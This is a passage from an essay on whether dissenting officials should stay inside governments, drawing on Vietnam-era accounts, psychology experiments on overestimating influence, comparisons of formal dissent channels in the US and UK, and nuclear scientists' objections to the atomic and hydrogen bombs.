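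Lösener's bargain is harder to classify. The exemption for half-Jews spared many people, and Luban treats his compromises as serving a worthy purpose. But Lösener got the exemption by helping to write laws that humiliated everyone they still covered, and those laws helped establish a regime of the kind Margalit describes. It is difficult to see how drafting them could be merely bad on Margalit's definition. Moltke seldom faced this problem because he usually asked his superiors to spare prisoners or hostages without offering to help with another crime in exchange.

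Margalit also points out that Czechoslovakia was the victim of the Munich agreement and not a party to it. Similarly, the people harmed by an insider's bargain usually have no say in its terms.

Most governments are not inhuman in Margalit's sense, so most officials who bargain with them risk making a bad compromise rather than a rotten one. Margalit's absolute ban on rotten compromises does not tell them which bad ones are worth making. But they can ask what the government gets in return for a concession and who will suffer for it.

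## Why do insiders overestimate their influence?

To know what a concession was worth, an official has to judge how much of it was her own doing. If she overestimates her part, staying will look better than it is. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, describes this happening to American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. He had been one of them, as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

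Thomson thought an official's most valuable asset was a reputation for being effective. Officials protected it by keeping quiet about today's decision so that people would listen to them about a later one. He called this the effectiveness trap, and saw rich and famous men fall into it as well as young ones. Some later decision might always matter more, so an official can put off using her influence indefinitely and never find out how much she has.

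Dissenters who did speak up faced what Thomson called "domestication". When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had heard the argument, and the war kept growing. President Lyndon Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

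Ball resented this description. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), he wrote that Johnson used the label to explain away his dissent in case outsiders heard of it, and that he had seriously been trying to get the country out of Vietnam. Both men may be right, since Ball could argue in earnest while his listeners treated his dissent as a ritual. In July 1965 Johnson let him argue at length against sending more combat troops, then announced an increase from 75,000 to 125,000. Thomson concedes that matters might have gotten worse faster without Ball. But more than 300,000 American troops were in Vietnam when Ball left in the fall of 1966, so he did not slow the escalation much, if at all.

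The government also had its doubters defend the war, because outside critics were more likely to trust them. One of Thomson's White House colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title but lost.

Some of the moderates' own proposals made things worse. State Department planners who opposed bombing North Vietnam suggested sending ground troops to the South instead, as a bargaining chip. Other officials recommended bombing because they dreaded a ground war. By late 1965 the United States was doing both, with no negotiations in sight. Each group could have believed it was arguing for the less dangerous course.

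### Why the worst policies can be the hardest to leave

Officials who doubt a policy often stay as it gets worse, and Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, explains why. An official who resigns still has to live in the country whose policy she was trying to change, whereas a customer who gives up on a bad product no longer has to care about it. If she thinks her departure would make the policy worse, she fears leaving more when the government can do more harm. Hirschman even saw some use in spineless officials, because a dangerous government needs a few sensible people inside when a crisis comes, though he suspected there would be too many such officials. He also thought that official dissenters lose power because everyone can predict what they will say.

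As a policy becomes more harmful, an official's staying becomes more valuable only if she still has influence. Suppose the policy becomes ten times as harmful while her chance of stopping it falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The expected benefit of her staying has not changed, but if she notices only the growing harm, she will think she is needed ten times as much.

James Comey, whom Trump fired as FBI director in 2017, described how an official's influence can disappear in small steps. According to CNN's summary of his newspaper article, *Comey says Trump officials like Barr make 'compromises' to survive administration* (2019), officials first sit silent while the president lies, then praise him in public, then make further compromises to stay, until they are using his language. Comey included himself, writing in a passage quoted in *No! Minister*, a guide for British civil servants, that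 he must have agreed that Trump had drawn the largest inauguration crowd in history, because he had not challenged the claim.

Comey was explaining the conduct of William Barr, the attorney general, but BloombergQuint's *Donald Trump Has Finally Found His Soulmate* argues that Barr had all the inner strength he needed. That is probably right, because Barr had favored broad presidential power for decades and so had less to give up than Comey supposed. The small steps better explain the conduct of an official who did object at the start. Those steps can lead to what Arendt warned about, which is that people forget they chose evil.

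### Honest error and self-deception

An official can overestimate her influence through honest error or self-deception. Her error is honest if the evidence misleads her and she would change her mind on seeing better evidence. She deceives herself if she treats the evidence unevenly because she wants a particular answer, for example by accepting every sign of success and looking for flaws in every sign of failure. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that she can do this without secretly knowing the truth.

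Insiders can honestly overestimate their influence because they see only part of how a decision was made. An official remembers the meeting where she argued and sees the milder text that came out of it. She may never learn about the phone call from an ally that changed the minister's mind. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples to estimate how much each spouse contributed to household activities. In 27 couples the two estimates added up to more than 100 percent on average. People also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments, which suggests that they overclaimed mainly because they remembered their own actions better, not because they were flattering themselves. In 2016 Juliana Schroeder and colleagues found that people overclaim more in larger groups, and most government policies are the work of many people.

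Thomson's examples of wishful thinking look more like self-deception. In January 1965 he told one of the administration's most senior officials that he was worried about plans to bomb North Vietnam. The official told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would take over in Saigon and invite the Americans to leave before the bombing could start. After the bombing began, doubters kept telling each other that there would be a peace conference within six months because the war couldn't go on.

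An official may be overestimating her influence if she treats every outcome as a reason to stay, taking a softer policy as evidence that she is effective and a harsher one as evidence that she is needed even more.

### What the experiments show

Psychologists have tested several of these steps separately, with very uneven results.

In 1975 Ellen Langer reported an "illusion of control" among people with lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, compared with $1.96 for those who had received one at random. But people might also ask for more because they like their ticket or fear the regret of selling a winner, without thinking it likelier to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing did not make people feel likelier to win. *Illusion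 of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the last experiment with 3,064 people, who estimated the chance that each of three boxes held a dollar. About 22 percent gave uneven odds, both among those who had chosen a box and among those who had received one at random.

So having a choice probably does not create the illusion. Langer thought competition, familiarity and active involvement could also create it. All three are common in an official's work, but the box experiment did not test them. People do sometimes treat luck as skill. In *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?*, participants who let someone else choose their lottery numbers tended to prefer a capable person to a merely kind one.

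These are games of pure chance, whereas an official usually has some influence and has to guess how much. Klusowski and colleagues mention that people's estimates of their control are "regressive", a finding that fits her case better. Someone who can't tell how much control she has will guess somewhere in the middle, which is too low if she has a lot and too high if she has almost none. Officials with little influence would then overestimate it even if they were honest with themselves.

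Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment came from an interest in decisions like those over Vietnam. He asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Students whose own choice had turned out badly then gave the same part about $13 million of a further $20 million. The other groups gave about $8 million to $9.5 million. Some later studies found no such effect, but a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people escalate more when they made the first decision.

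There is evidence from real institutions too. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. This supports Thomson's point about "ego investment", that the men who had chosen the war could not admit error. The implication for someone who opposed the war is less clear. She has invested in the decision to stay and may defend it in the same way, but these studies did not test that.

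An insider also has to judge whether a compromise was fair, and the evidence on this is stronger. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the case file from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair bargained for the injured man and the other for the driver he was suing, and both predicted what a judge would award. When students learned their roles before reading the file, their predictions differed by about $18,500, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed to settle.

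There are fewer independent replications than for the lottery studies, but real negotiators show a similar bias. Babcock and two colleagues asked union and school board leaders in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to theirs. Teachers in the districts the unions chose earned about $700 a year more than those in the districts the boards chose. An official also knows her role before she reads any file. But her position is more complicated than a litigant's, because she belongs to the government and also sees herself as its opponent.

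Moral licensing is the hypothesis that people who have done something good then feel free to behave worse, as an official might let the next order pass after softening the last one. In 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just had the chance to hire a strong Black or female applicant were later more willing to say that a job suited a white person or a man. In *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues repeated the study with 932 people and found almost no effect for race and an effect in the opposite direction for gender.

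*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, it found no licensing effect when people acted unobserved, but a medium-sized one (about half a standard deviation) when others were watching. Officials usually act in front of colleagues, so the effect may matter to them. But the observed and unobserved results came from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, and the tasks were things like giving to charity, not approving a cruel policy. Even if licensing is real, it would explain why an official stops objecting, not why she overestimates her influence.

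Experiments on whether people slide gradually into wrongdoing have had conflicting results. In 2009 Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman found that people checking someone else's estimates accepted inflated ones more often when the inflation grew slowly. Their task is close to an official's situation. However, Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct, which she denies, in other papers. In 2015 David Welsh and colleagues also found that people cheated more when the rewards for cheating rose gradually. But Nils Köbis and colleagues found in four experiments in 2017 that people were more likely to pay a large bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they had paid a small one first. All these experiments were short, whereas Comey was describing months and Lösener's slide took years. Histories like Lösener's are better evidence that officials can slide, though they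 cannot show how often it happens.

### Counting a softened draft as a win

In the summer of 1964 Johnson asked for a wide range of options on Vietnam. According to Thomson, Johnson's advisers gave him one real option, bombing the North, and two phony ones, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away. An official who had argued against blowing up the world could have believed that he had moderated the policy.

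Insiders can also overestimate their influence when colleagues pad a draft because they expect it to be cut. Suppose a ministry wants to detain asylum seekers for up to 60 days. The minister's adviser knows that a lawyer in the department cuts whatever he sends her, so he writes 180. She argues for a week and gets it down to 60, with a medical check for children. She counts this as saving each person up to 120 days in detention, but the ministry has the 60 days it wanted. Her only gain is the medical check, and the adviser may have been ready to concede that too. After ten such drafts, she would count ten wins but might not have shortened anyone's detention.

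The lawyer may still be useful, because without her review the adviser might have asked for 90 days and got them. But the drop from 180 days to 60 isn't evidence that she is. She would learn more from what the ministry wanted before it knew she would review the draft, or from what gets through when she is on leave.

A 1972 experiment by Alan Benton, Harold Kelley and Barry Liebling suggests how convincing these wins can feel. Participants bargained over money with an opponent who was following a script. The psychologist Robert Cialdini reports in *Influence* that when the opponent started with an extreme demand and then retreated, people felt more responsible for the final deal and thought they had talked him down, although the script had already fixed his concessions. They made the same mistake as the lawyer, though they were bargaining over small sums and not over a policy with victims.

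Even a real concession can achieve little, as Hall Hall found when ministers ignored the corrected Brexit talking points. Her American audiences pointed out the difference between the talking points and what ministers were saying, but a lawyer who never meets a detainee doesn't get that kind of feedback.

### Checking one's own influence

The lawyer could write down a forecast before each argument and have someone outside the department score it later. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability she gave and what happened, counting 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose she gives herself a 70 percent chance of removing a clause on ten occasions and succeeds three times:

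(3 × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.37

If she had said 30 percent each time, she would have scored 0.21 (lower is better). Ten cases are too few to prove much, but a gap this large should worry her.

This tests whether she can predict success, but a clause may disappear for reasons unrelated to her. So she should also write down how likely it is to disappear if she says nothing. The difference between the two forecasts is her estimate of her influence. To check this, she could toss a coin to decide whether to object to minor points of drafting, then compare the results after a year. She could not do this when someone's liberty was at stake, and her influence over small points may be a poor guide to her influence over large ones.

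The scorer should not be a colleague who has also decided to stay, because that colleague would share the insider's wish. Secrecy laws may rule out a friend, but a retired official with a security clearance could do the scoring.

Predictions about a replacement are also worth writing down. *No! Minister* quotes Mark Esper, the last confirmed defense secretary of Trump's first term, who stayed partly because he feared Trump would put a loyalist in his place. Trump fired him in November 2020 and appointed Christopher Miller as acting secretary. Miller soon announced troop cuts in Afghanistan and Iraq, but the military did not help Trump stay in power. This outcome was milder than the worst Esper feared, although Miller had only ten weeks in the job and other people also stood in the way.

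Warning officials about bias is unlikely to be enough. In a later experiment with the motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues found that telling people about the bias did not narrow the gap between their predictions. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. An official could do the same by writing the strongest argument that she has changed nothing. She could also use her calendar to compare the hours she spends changing the policy with the hours she spends defending it, which would have shown Thomson's colleague that he mostly defended it.

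### The opposite error

People who leave can deceive themselves too. Hirschman observed that emigrants sacrifice a lot to leave their country and then feel a strong need to like the new one, so the old country looks "more abominable than ever". An official who has given up her salary and many of her friends may likewise need to believe that staying was useless.

Thomson had already left the government when he wrote that it had neutralized its dissenters, so his account may also be self-justifying. His admission that Ball might have slowed things down makes it more credible. Newland's conclusion that she and her colleagues should have resigned together at the beginning is harder to dismiss as self-justification, because she was condemning two years of her own work.

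An official who resigns can use the same check as one who stays. Before leaving, she can list the measures she thinks her successor will let through and ask the same outsider to check the list a year later. If harsh measures of the kind she used to block begin to pass, she had more influence than she may now want to believe.

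## Do formal dissent channels make staying worthwhile?

An official who cannot tell whether she is changing anything could object through a formal procedure. Someone then has to receive her objection, and an outsider can later check what became of it. Such procedures are supposed to give officials a real alternative to obeying or resigning. Whether they do depends on what superiors must do with an objection, and the three best-known procedures differ a good deal on this.

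### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970 a group of American diplomats signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia. According to *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, Nixon's impulse was to "fire the sons of bitches", but the State Department resisted and the diplomats kept their jobs. In February 1971 the department gave its officers a right to dissent, but the head of the Open Forum, a staff discussion group, complained that nobody had to act on what dissenters wrote. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) recounts that the department responded in April 1972 by formally creating the Dissent Channel and making its Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, responsible for it. Managers also hoped to stop leaks, and one of them, William Macomber, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house."

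The procedure has three steps.

1. A US citizen whom the department employs directly writes a message about a substantive question of foreign policy. Contractors cannot use the channel, and complaints about management go elsewhere.
2. The message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, which passes it to a few senior officials.
3. The staff replies, usually within 60 days. Nobody has to resolve the disagreement.

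The 1998 text of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* threatens discipline for anyone who retaliates against a dissenter or reveals who wrote a message. But the office that enforces the federal whistleblower law told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that it is "untested" whether the law also covers the dissent channel. POGO's 2020 study, *Stifling Dissent*, found little sign that retaliators face consequences. In 1978 a grievance board decided that an ambassador had pushed a labor officer, Arthur Purcell, into retirement over his messages, but the ambassador kept his post for three more years. Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates in 1994 and received a reprimand.

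Diplomats averaged almost nine messages a year through the dissent channel between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The number fell to five in one year under Reagan. Many officers told the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* that they were afraid to use the channel, while the service's director general suggested that the decline might be a sign of success. The numbers fit both explanations, since officers might avoid the channel out of fear or not need it because they can argue freely with their boss.

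### What the messages changed

The best success on record is a 2013 message from David Holmes, who complained that overlapping offices were confusing American diplomacy in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The message reached the secretary of state and prompted a review, and the Obama administration planned to close one of the offices. Holmes was proposing a better way to achieve his superiors' existing goals, whereas a moderating insider usually asks superiors to change their goals.

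Joseph Cassidy sent a dissent message about five years after the invasion of Iraq, challenging the American embassy's political strategy there. He remembers hearing that someone had raised it at the National Security Council, but he doesn't recall a formal reply. Much later, people on the planning staff told him informally that it had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

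Dissenters also sometimes want a more forceful policy, rather than a milder one. In 2016, fifty-one diplomats urged military strikes against Assad's government in Syria. The secretary of state, John Kerry, met several of them and reportedly sympathized, but Obama did not order the strikes.

The Syria message had the most signatures of any until January 2017, when more than 1,000 employees signed one against Trump's first travel ban. That was about twenty times the number that The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* gives for Syria. The travel ban memo leaked almost at once, and the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go." Its main author, Bethany Milton, told POGO that she never felt any retaliation, but she believes one colleague did and quietly retired.

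There is no good evidence that the memo changed the ban, because the court rulings against the first version are enough to explain the later revisions. The public learned from the memo that many of the people who would have to administer the ban thought it was a mistake, but only because someone broke the channel's confidentiality rule. With a thousand signers, the memo was more like a petition than advice, and the administration treated it that way.

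### The channel since 2025

In early 2025 diplomats and aid officials used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting inquiries in Congress. The journal belongs to AFSA, which gives awards for dissent and has an interest in the channel's reputation. The administration still closed the agency in July 2025.

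The State Department's dissent channel still exists, at least on paper. Department rules dated January 2026 exempt messages sent through it from the review that other statements on official matters need. The department has marked its manual's entries on the Open Forum and the Policy Planning Staff "under review" since April 2025, but it is unclear whether this is significant.

The protection around the channel has weakened more visibly. After the Environmental Protection Agency suspended employees in July 2025 for a public letter of dissent, The Foreign Service Journal (2025) warned that the channel might lose its protection under the Foreign Service Act of 1980. The EPA employees, however, had gone public, which users of the channel are not supposed to do. AFSA has already lost its status as a union, so the department no longer consults it on changes to personnel rules. AFSA had counted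 43 substantive changes by the fall of 2026, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

AlterNet, summarizing a Politico article, reports that a diplomat's promotion now depends partly on having shown "fidelity" to the administration's goals. Because the diplomatic service dismisses people who aren't promoted in time, this requirement could deter dissent more than any change to the dissent channel's rules. One senior official told Politico that in Trump's first term people would have said that something was wrong and the White House should know, but that nobody does now.

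### Making the minister sign

The British procedure is directed at the minister. Each department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, is also its "accounting officer" and answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. Freeguard explains that this official can object to a minister's spending decision on four grounds: regularity (whether Parliament has authorized the spending), propriety, value for money and feasibility.

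The official first raises the problem with the minister, which leads to "a long period of vigorous argument", according to Civil Service World. If the minister insists, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official then carries out the decision, but the minister answers for it. The official collection *Ministerial Directions* notes that the government has been expected to publish these orders since 2011. If an order has to stay confidential, the official sends it, with reasons, to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*.

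Ministers issued 19 directions in 2020, up from five in 2019. Most of the 2020 directions concerned emergency support for businesses during the pandemic, when nobody could show value for money in time (Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*). In the decade before, the average was below three a year. The Institute for Government says ministers warned about a plan normally choose another option. If so, the published directions are the cases in which the warning did not change the minister's mind, and the count misses most of the procedure's effect. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is what people in Whitehall report, not a count of abandoned plans.

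A ministerial direction can matter later even if the spending goes ahead. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the permanent secretary of Britain's aid ministry, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because he thought it was a very poor use of aid. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to proceed. Auditors and a parliamentary committee took up the objection, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful, relying partly on Lankester's advice. Malaysia still got the dam, and the British government found the money elsewhere.

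The procedure's weakness is that it limits the grounds on which officials can object. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, asked for a direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because he lacked evidence that it would deter enough people to be worth the cost. The home secretary, Priti Patel, gave it. The procedure let Rycroft formally object that the plan might waste money, but not that it was cruel. A direction also decides only who answers to Parliament, so it didn't relieve the officials who then arranged the flights of any blame they bore.

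### The Foreign Office and Gaza

Junior officials have no such power to make a minister sign. In May 2025, Foreign Office staff wrote to David Lammy to question continued arms sales to Israel and what they called its disregard for international law. The BBC reported that this was at least the fourth such letter since late 2023. Robbins and Dyer replied within thirteen days and reminded the staff that they could resign. Many American dissenters wait longer for a reply, and get it from less senior officials.

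The two men were right that civil servants cannot expect to set foreign policy. But whether an official's work helps someone break the law is a question with an answer, and telling her that resignation is honorable doesn't answer it. Britain did take a harder line with Israel later that year, sanctioning two Israeli ministers in June and recognizing a Palestinian state in September. Members of Parliament and allied governments were also pressing for such steps, however, and no public evidence connects the steps to the letter.

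The American government received the same disagreement more warmly but with much the same result, as it went on arming Israel. When American diplomats dissented over Gaza in 2023, a spokesman said the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, welcomed the channel and wanted to hear their opinions (Government Executive, *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent*, 2023). Blinken had said two years earlier that he read and answered every message, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023).

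### Differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its dissent procedure in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It is the most demanding of the three because managers have to decide who is right. When POGO studied the procedure, it had these steps:

1. An employee or contractor disputes a decision on a technical, legal or policy matter, after trying to settle it informally or explaining why not. A surrogate can submit the dissent to keep the author's name secret.
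2. The program's manager helps set up a panel of at least three people, from outside the chains of command involved if possible. One of them should come from a list the dissenter supplies.
3. The panel and the dissenter agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
4. A senior manager decides. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official.
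5. The dissenter can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without a name.

Employees used this procedure about three times a year between 2010 and 2018. They used a simpler one, for objecting to decisions that were not yet final, almost fifteen times a year. Most full reviews between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120.

POGO says it is not uncommon for a dissent to lead the agency to change or clarify its policy. In 2019, for example, an employee disputed how the agency handled reactor fuel. He lost, but after he appealed, the agency clarified its policies and its top career official thanked him. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its operator proved that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults, but the agency rejected his appeal in 2014.

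Dissenters suffered for using even this careful procedure, or thought they did. In a 2016 survey, every respondent reported some bad consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. The group was tiny, and people who have lost an argument may see a slight where none was meant. But Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager, wrote in 2017 that executives had described these dissents as "nuclear bombs", so at least some of the reported mistreatment was probably real.

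### Do the channels absorb dissent?

Hannah Gurman, a historian of American diplomats' dissent, argues in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that the Dissent Channel has had little effect on policy but has helped keep dissent quiet. A diplomat who resigned instead of using it, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), thought it allowed dissenters to "let off steam" as long as their dissent stayed inside the State Department. On both accounts, the channel domesticates dissenters by giving them a formal procedure, much as George Ball was domesticated by being given a regular turn to speak.

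The best evidence for their view is the case of Thomas Boyatt, who ran the Cyprus desk in 1974 and used the channel to criticize American policy on the coup and the Turkish invasion. When a House committee demanded his memo, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, refused on the ground that dissenters had written in confidence. The committee accepted a document that mixed Boyatt's text with other material to disguise it. Confidentiality was meant to protect dissenters, but here it shielded Kissinger, whom Boyatt was criticizing, and the memo stayed secret for more than thirty years.

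Yet Boyatt (2011) believes the country has benefited greatly from having an official channel for dissent. He chose not to give Congress the memo himself because he thought doing so would turn managers against later dissenters, and he has written that the decision haunts him. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) likewise maintains that dissent messages have changed policies or their timing, and have influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. Its recent examples are classified, so outsiders cannot check them.

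The criticism that a formal channel absorbs dissent is fair only if the dissenters would otherwise have done something more useful. Most officials who dislike a policy neither leak nor resign, and for them, writing a message that a court or historian may one day read is better than staying silent. The danger is greater with someone who was ready to resign but writes a memo instead. The channel did not have that effect on the diplomats who dissented over Bosnia in 1993, three of whom left within months.

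### Which features seem to matter

| | Dissent Channel | Ministerial direction | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Directly employed US citizens | Permanent secretary | Any employee or contractor |
| Who must respond | Policy Planning Staff | The minister | A panel, then a senior manager |
| Response required | A reply | A written order, or a change of plan | A decision, with an appeal |
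| Publication | Rare, usually after decades | Normal | If the dissenter asks and managers agree |

Requiring a reply to dissent achieves little by itself. Dissenters in Washington often got replies that restated existing policy, and one called his "mealy-mouthed" as early as 1975. The Project On Government Oversight found that procedures requiring a decision are much more likely to produce identifiable changes. Some of that difference must come from the subject of the dissent, since an agency can admit an error about reactor fuel far more easily than a president can admit one about a war. No study has separated the effect of the procedure from the effect of the subject.

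The evidence for publishing dissent is better, and comes mainly from Britain, where a minister who overrules an official has to sign a document that opponents will read. *Chapter 6 Increasing Accountability* suggests that even the prospect of scrutiny might make officials push back harder. But Chas Freeman, a former ambassador, told POGO that people sometimes won't write the truth if they fear it will come out. The NRC partly addresses this problem by letting dissenters ask for publication without their names.

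The evidence that an independent reader helps is weaker. The fuel dissent succeeded only when a second official looked at it, and Lankester's objection had its effect through auditors and judges who did not answer to Hurd. By contrast, the Policy Planning Staff works for the secretary whose policy the dissenter is attacking. But these are only a few cases, and a 2013 study for the NRC concluded that the most important factor is whether leaders want to hear dissent, which no rule can guarantee.

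A channel also adds little to the case for staying if an official can safely use it only once. Cassidy advised a colleague not to use the Dissent Channel unless "this is the issue of her career", because anyone who used it repeatedly could look disloyal. That may have been good career advice, but an official who follows it falls into Thomson's effectiveness trap, staying silent now to preserve influence for later.

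## What did scientists achieve by staying in nuclear weapons programs?

The State Department can usually find someone else to do a dissenting diplomat's job. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons had far fewer physicists to choose from, so scientists who objected to the weapons should have had more influence than most insiders. Several of them faced similar choices and made different decisions from one another.

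### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in early 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, from an essay he wrote forty years later, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day to hold down the German army. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

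The laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it. The officer admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. When he sailed on Christmas Eve, the official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

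Joseph Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the Manhattan Project. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. Since his colleagues did not know his reasons, his case is poor evidence of what an open resignation would have done.

Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Those who did gave him several reasons for staying. Many were curious whether their calculations were right and wanted to see the first test before joining any debate. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to take a stand when peace came. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said that Japan's cruelty to prisoners had also changed many people's minds about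 using the bomb. According to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge that Japan could not build an atomic bomb, so the original reason for the race did not apply to Japan. Waiting for the test or for peace worked much like the effectiveness trap, because the bomb already existed by the time either came.

Rotblat disagreed with the people whose motives he was describing, but he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave any differently if a similar war came again.

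### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory stayed and objected. On June 11, 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They thought other countries could catch up with America in three or four years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to agree on controls. If no agreement was possible, they still wanted to delay revealing the bomb so that rivals would start later.

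James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save.

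Compton also belonged to a scientific panel with much better access to the government, along with Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On June 16, the panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But it also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and invite suggestions for cooperation.

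The committee they advised had already decided on June 1 to use the bomb without warning. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, it accepted the panel's view of a demonstration on June 21. It suggested only that President Harry Truman tell the Soviets at the coming Potsdam conference that a new weapon was on its way. So the best-placed scientists got their way where they agreed with a decision already made, but not on most other points.

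Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the project, tried next. On July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed it with him, and 67 more people signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

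Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels, then used them to delay it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Compton to an army officer to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The Allies published surrender terms on July 26, and Japan's government rejected them. The terms were much vaguer than Szilard wanted, and he could not have taken credit for them even if they had matched his request exactly.

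These scientists achieved more once the bomb was public knowledge. Franck's committee became the nucleus of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and scientists from the project lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. The bill had the War Department's support and had seemed likely to pass quickly, but Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. The scientists probably made a difference, and Congress listened to them because they had built the bomb.

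### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against it, and all eight members present were opposed. Oppenheimer and five others wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to renounce it only if the Soviets did too, and thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test without inspectors.

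Although the committee's members objected to one weapon, they helped enlarge the rest of the arsenal. They recommended studying ways to produce more material for atomic bombs and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Oppenheimer had not been consistent about the hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that he supported it in 1944, opposed it in late 1945 and endorsed work on it again from 1947. Nine days before the 1949 report, he thought opposing it would be folly. He later said that James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, had persuaded him otherwise, and that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

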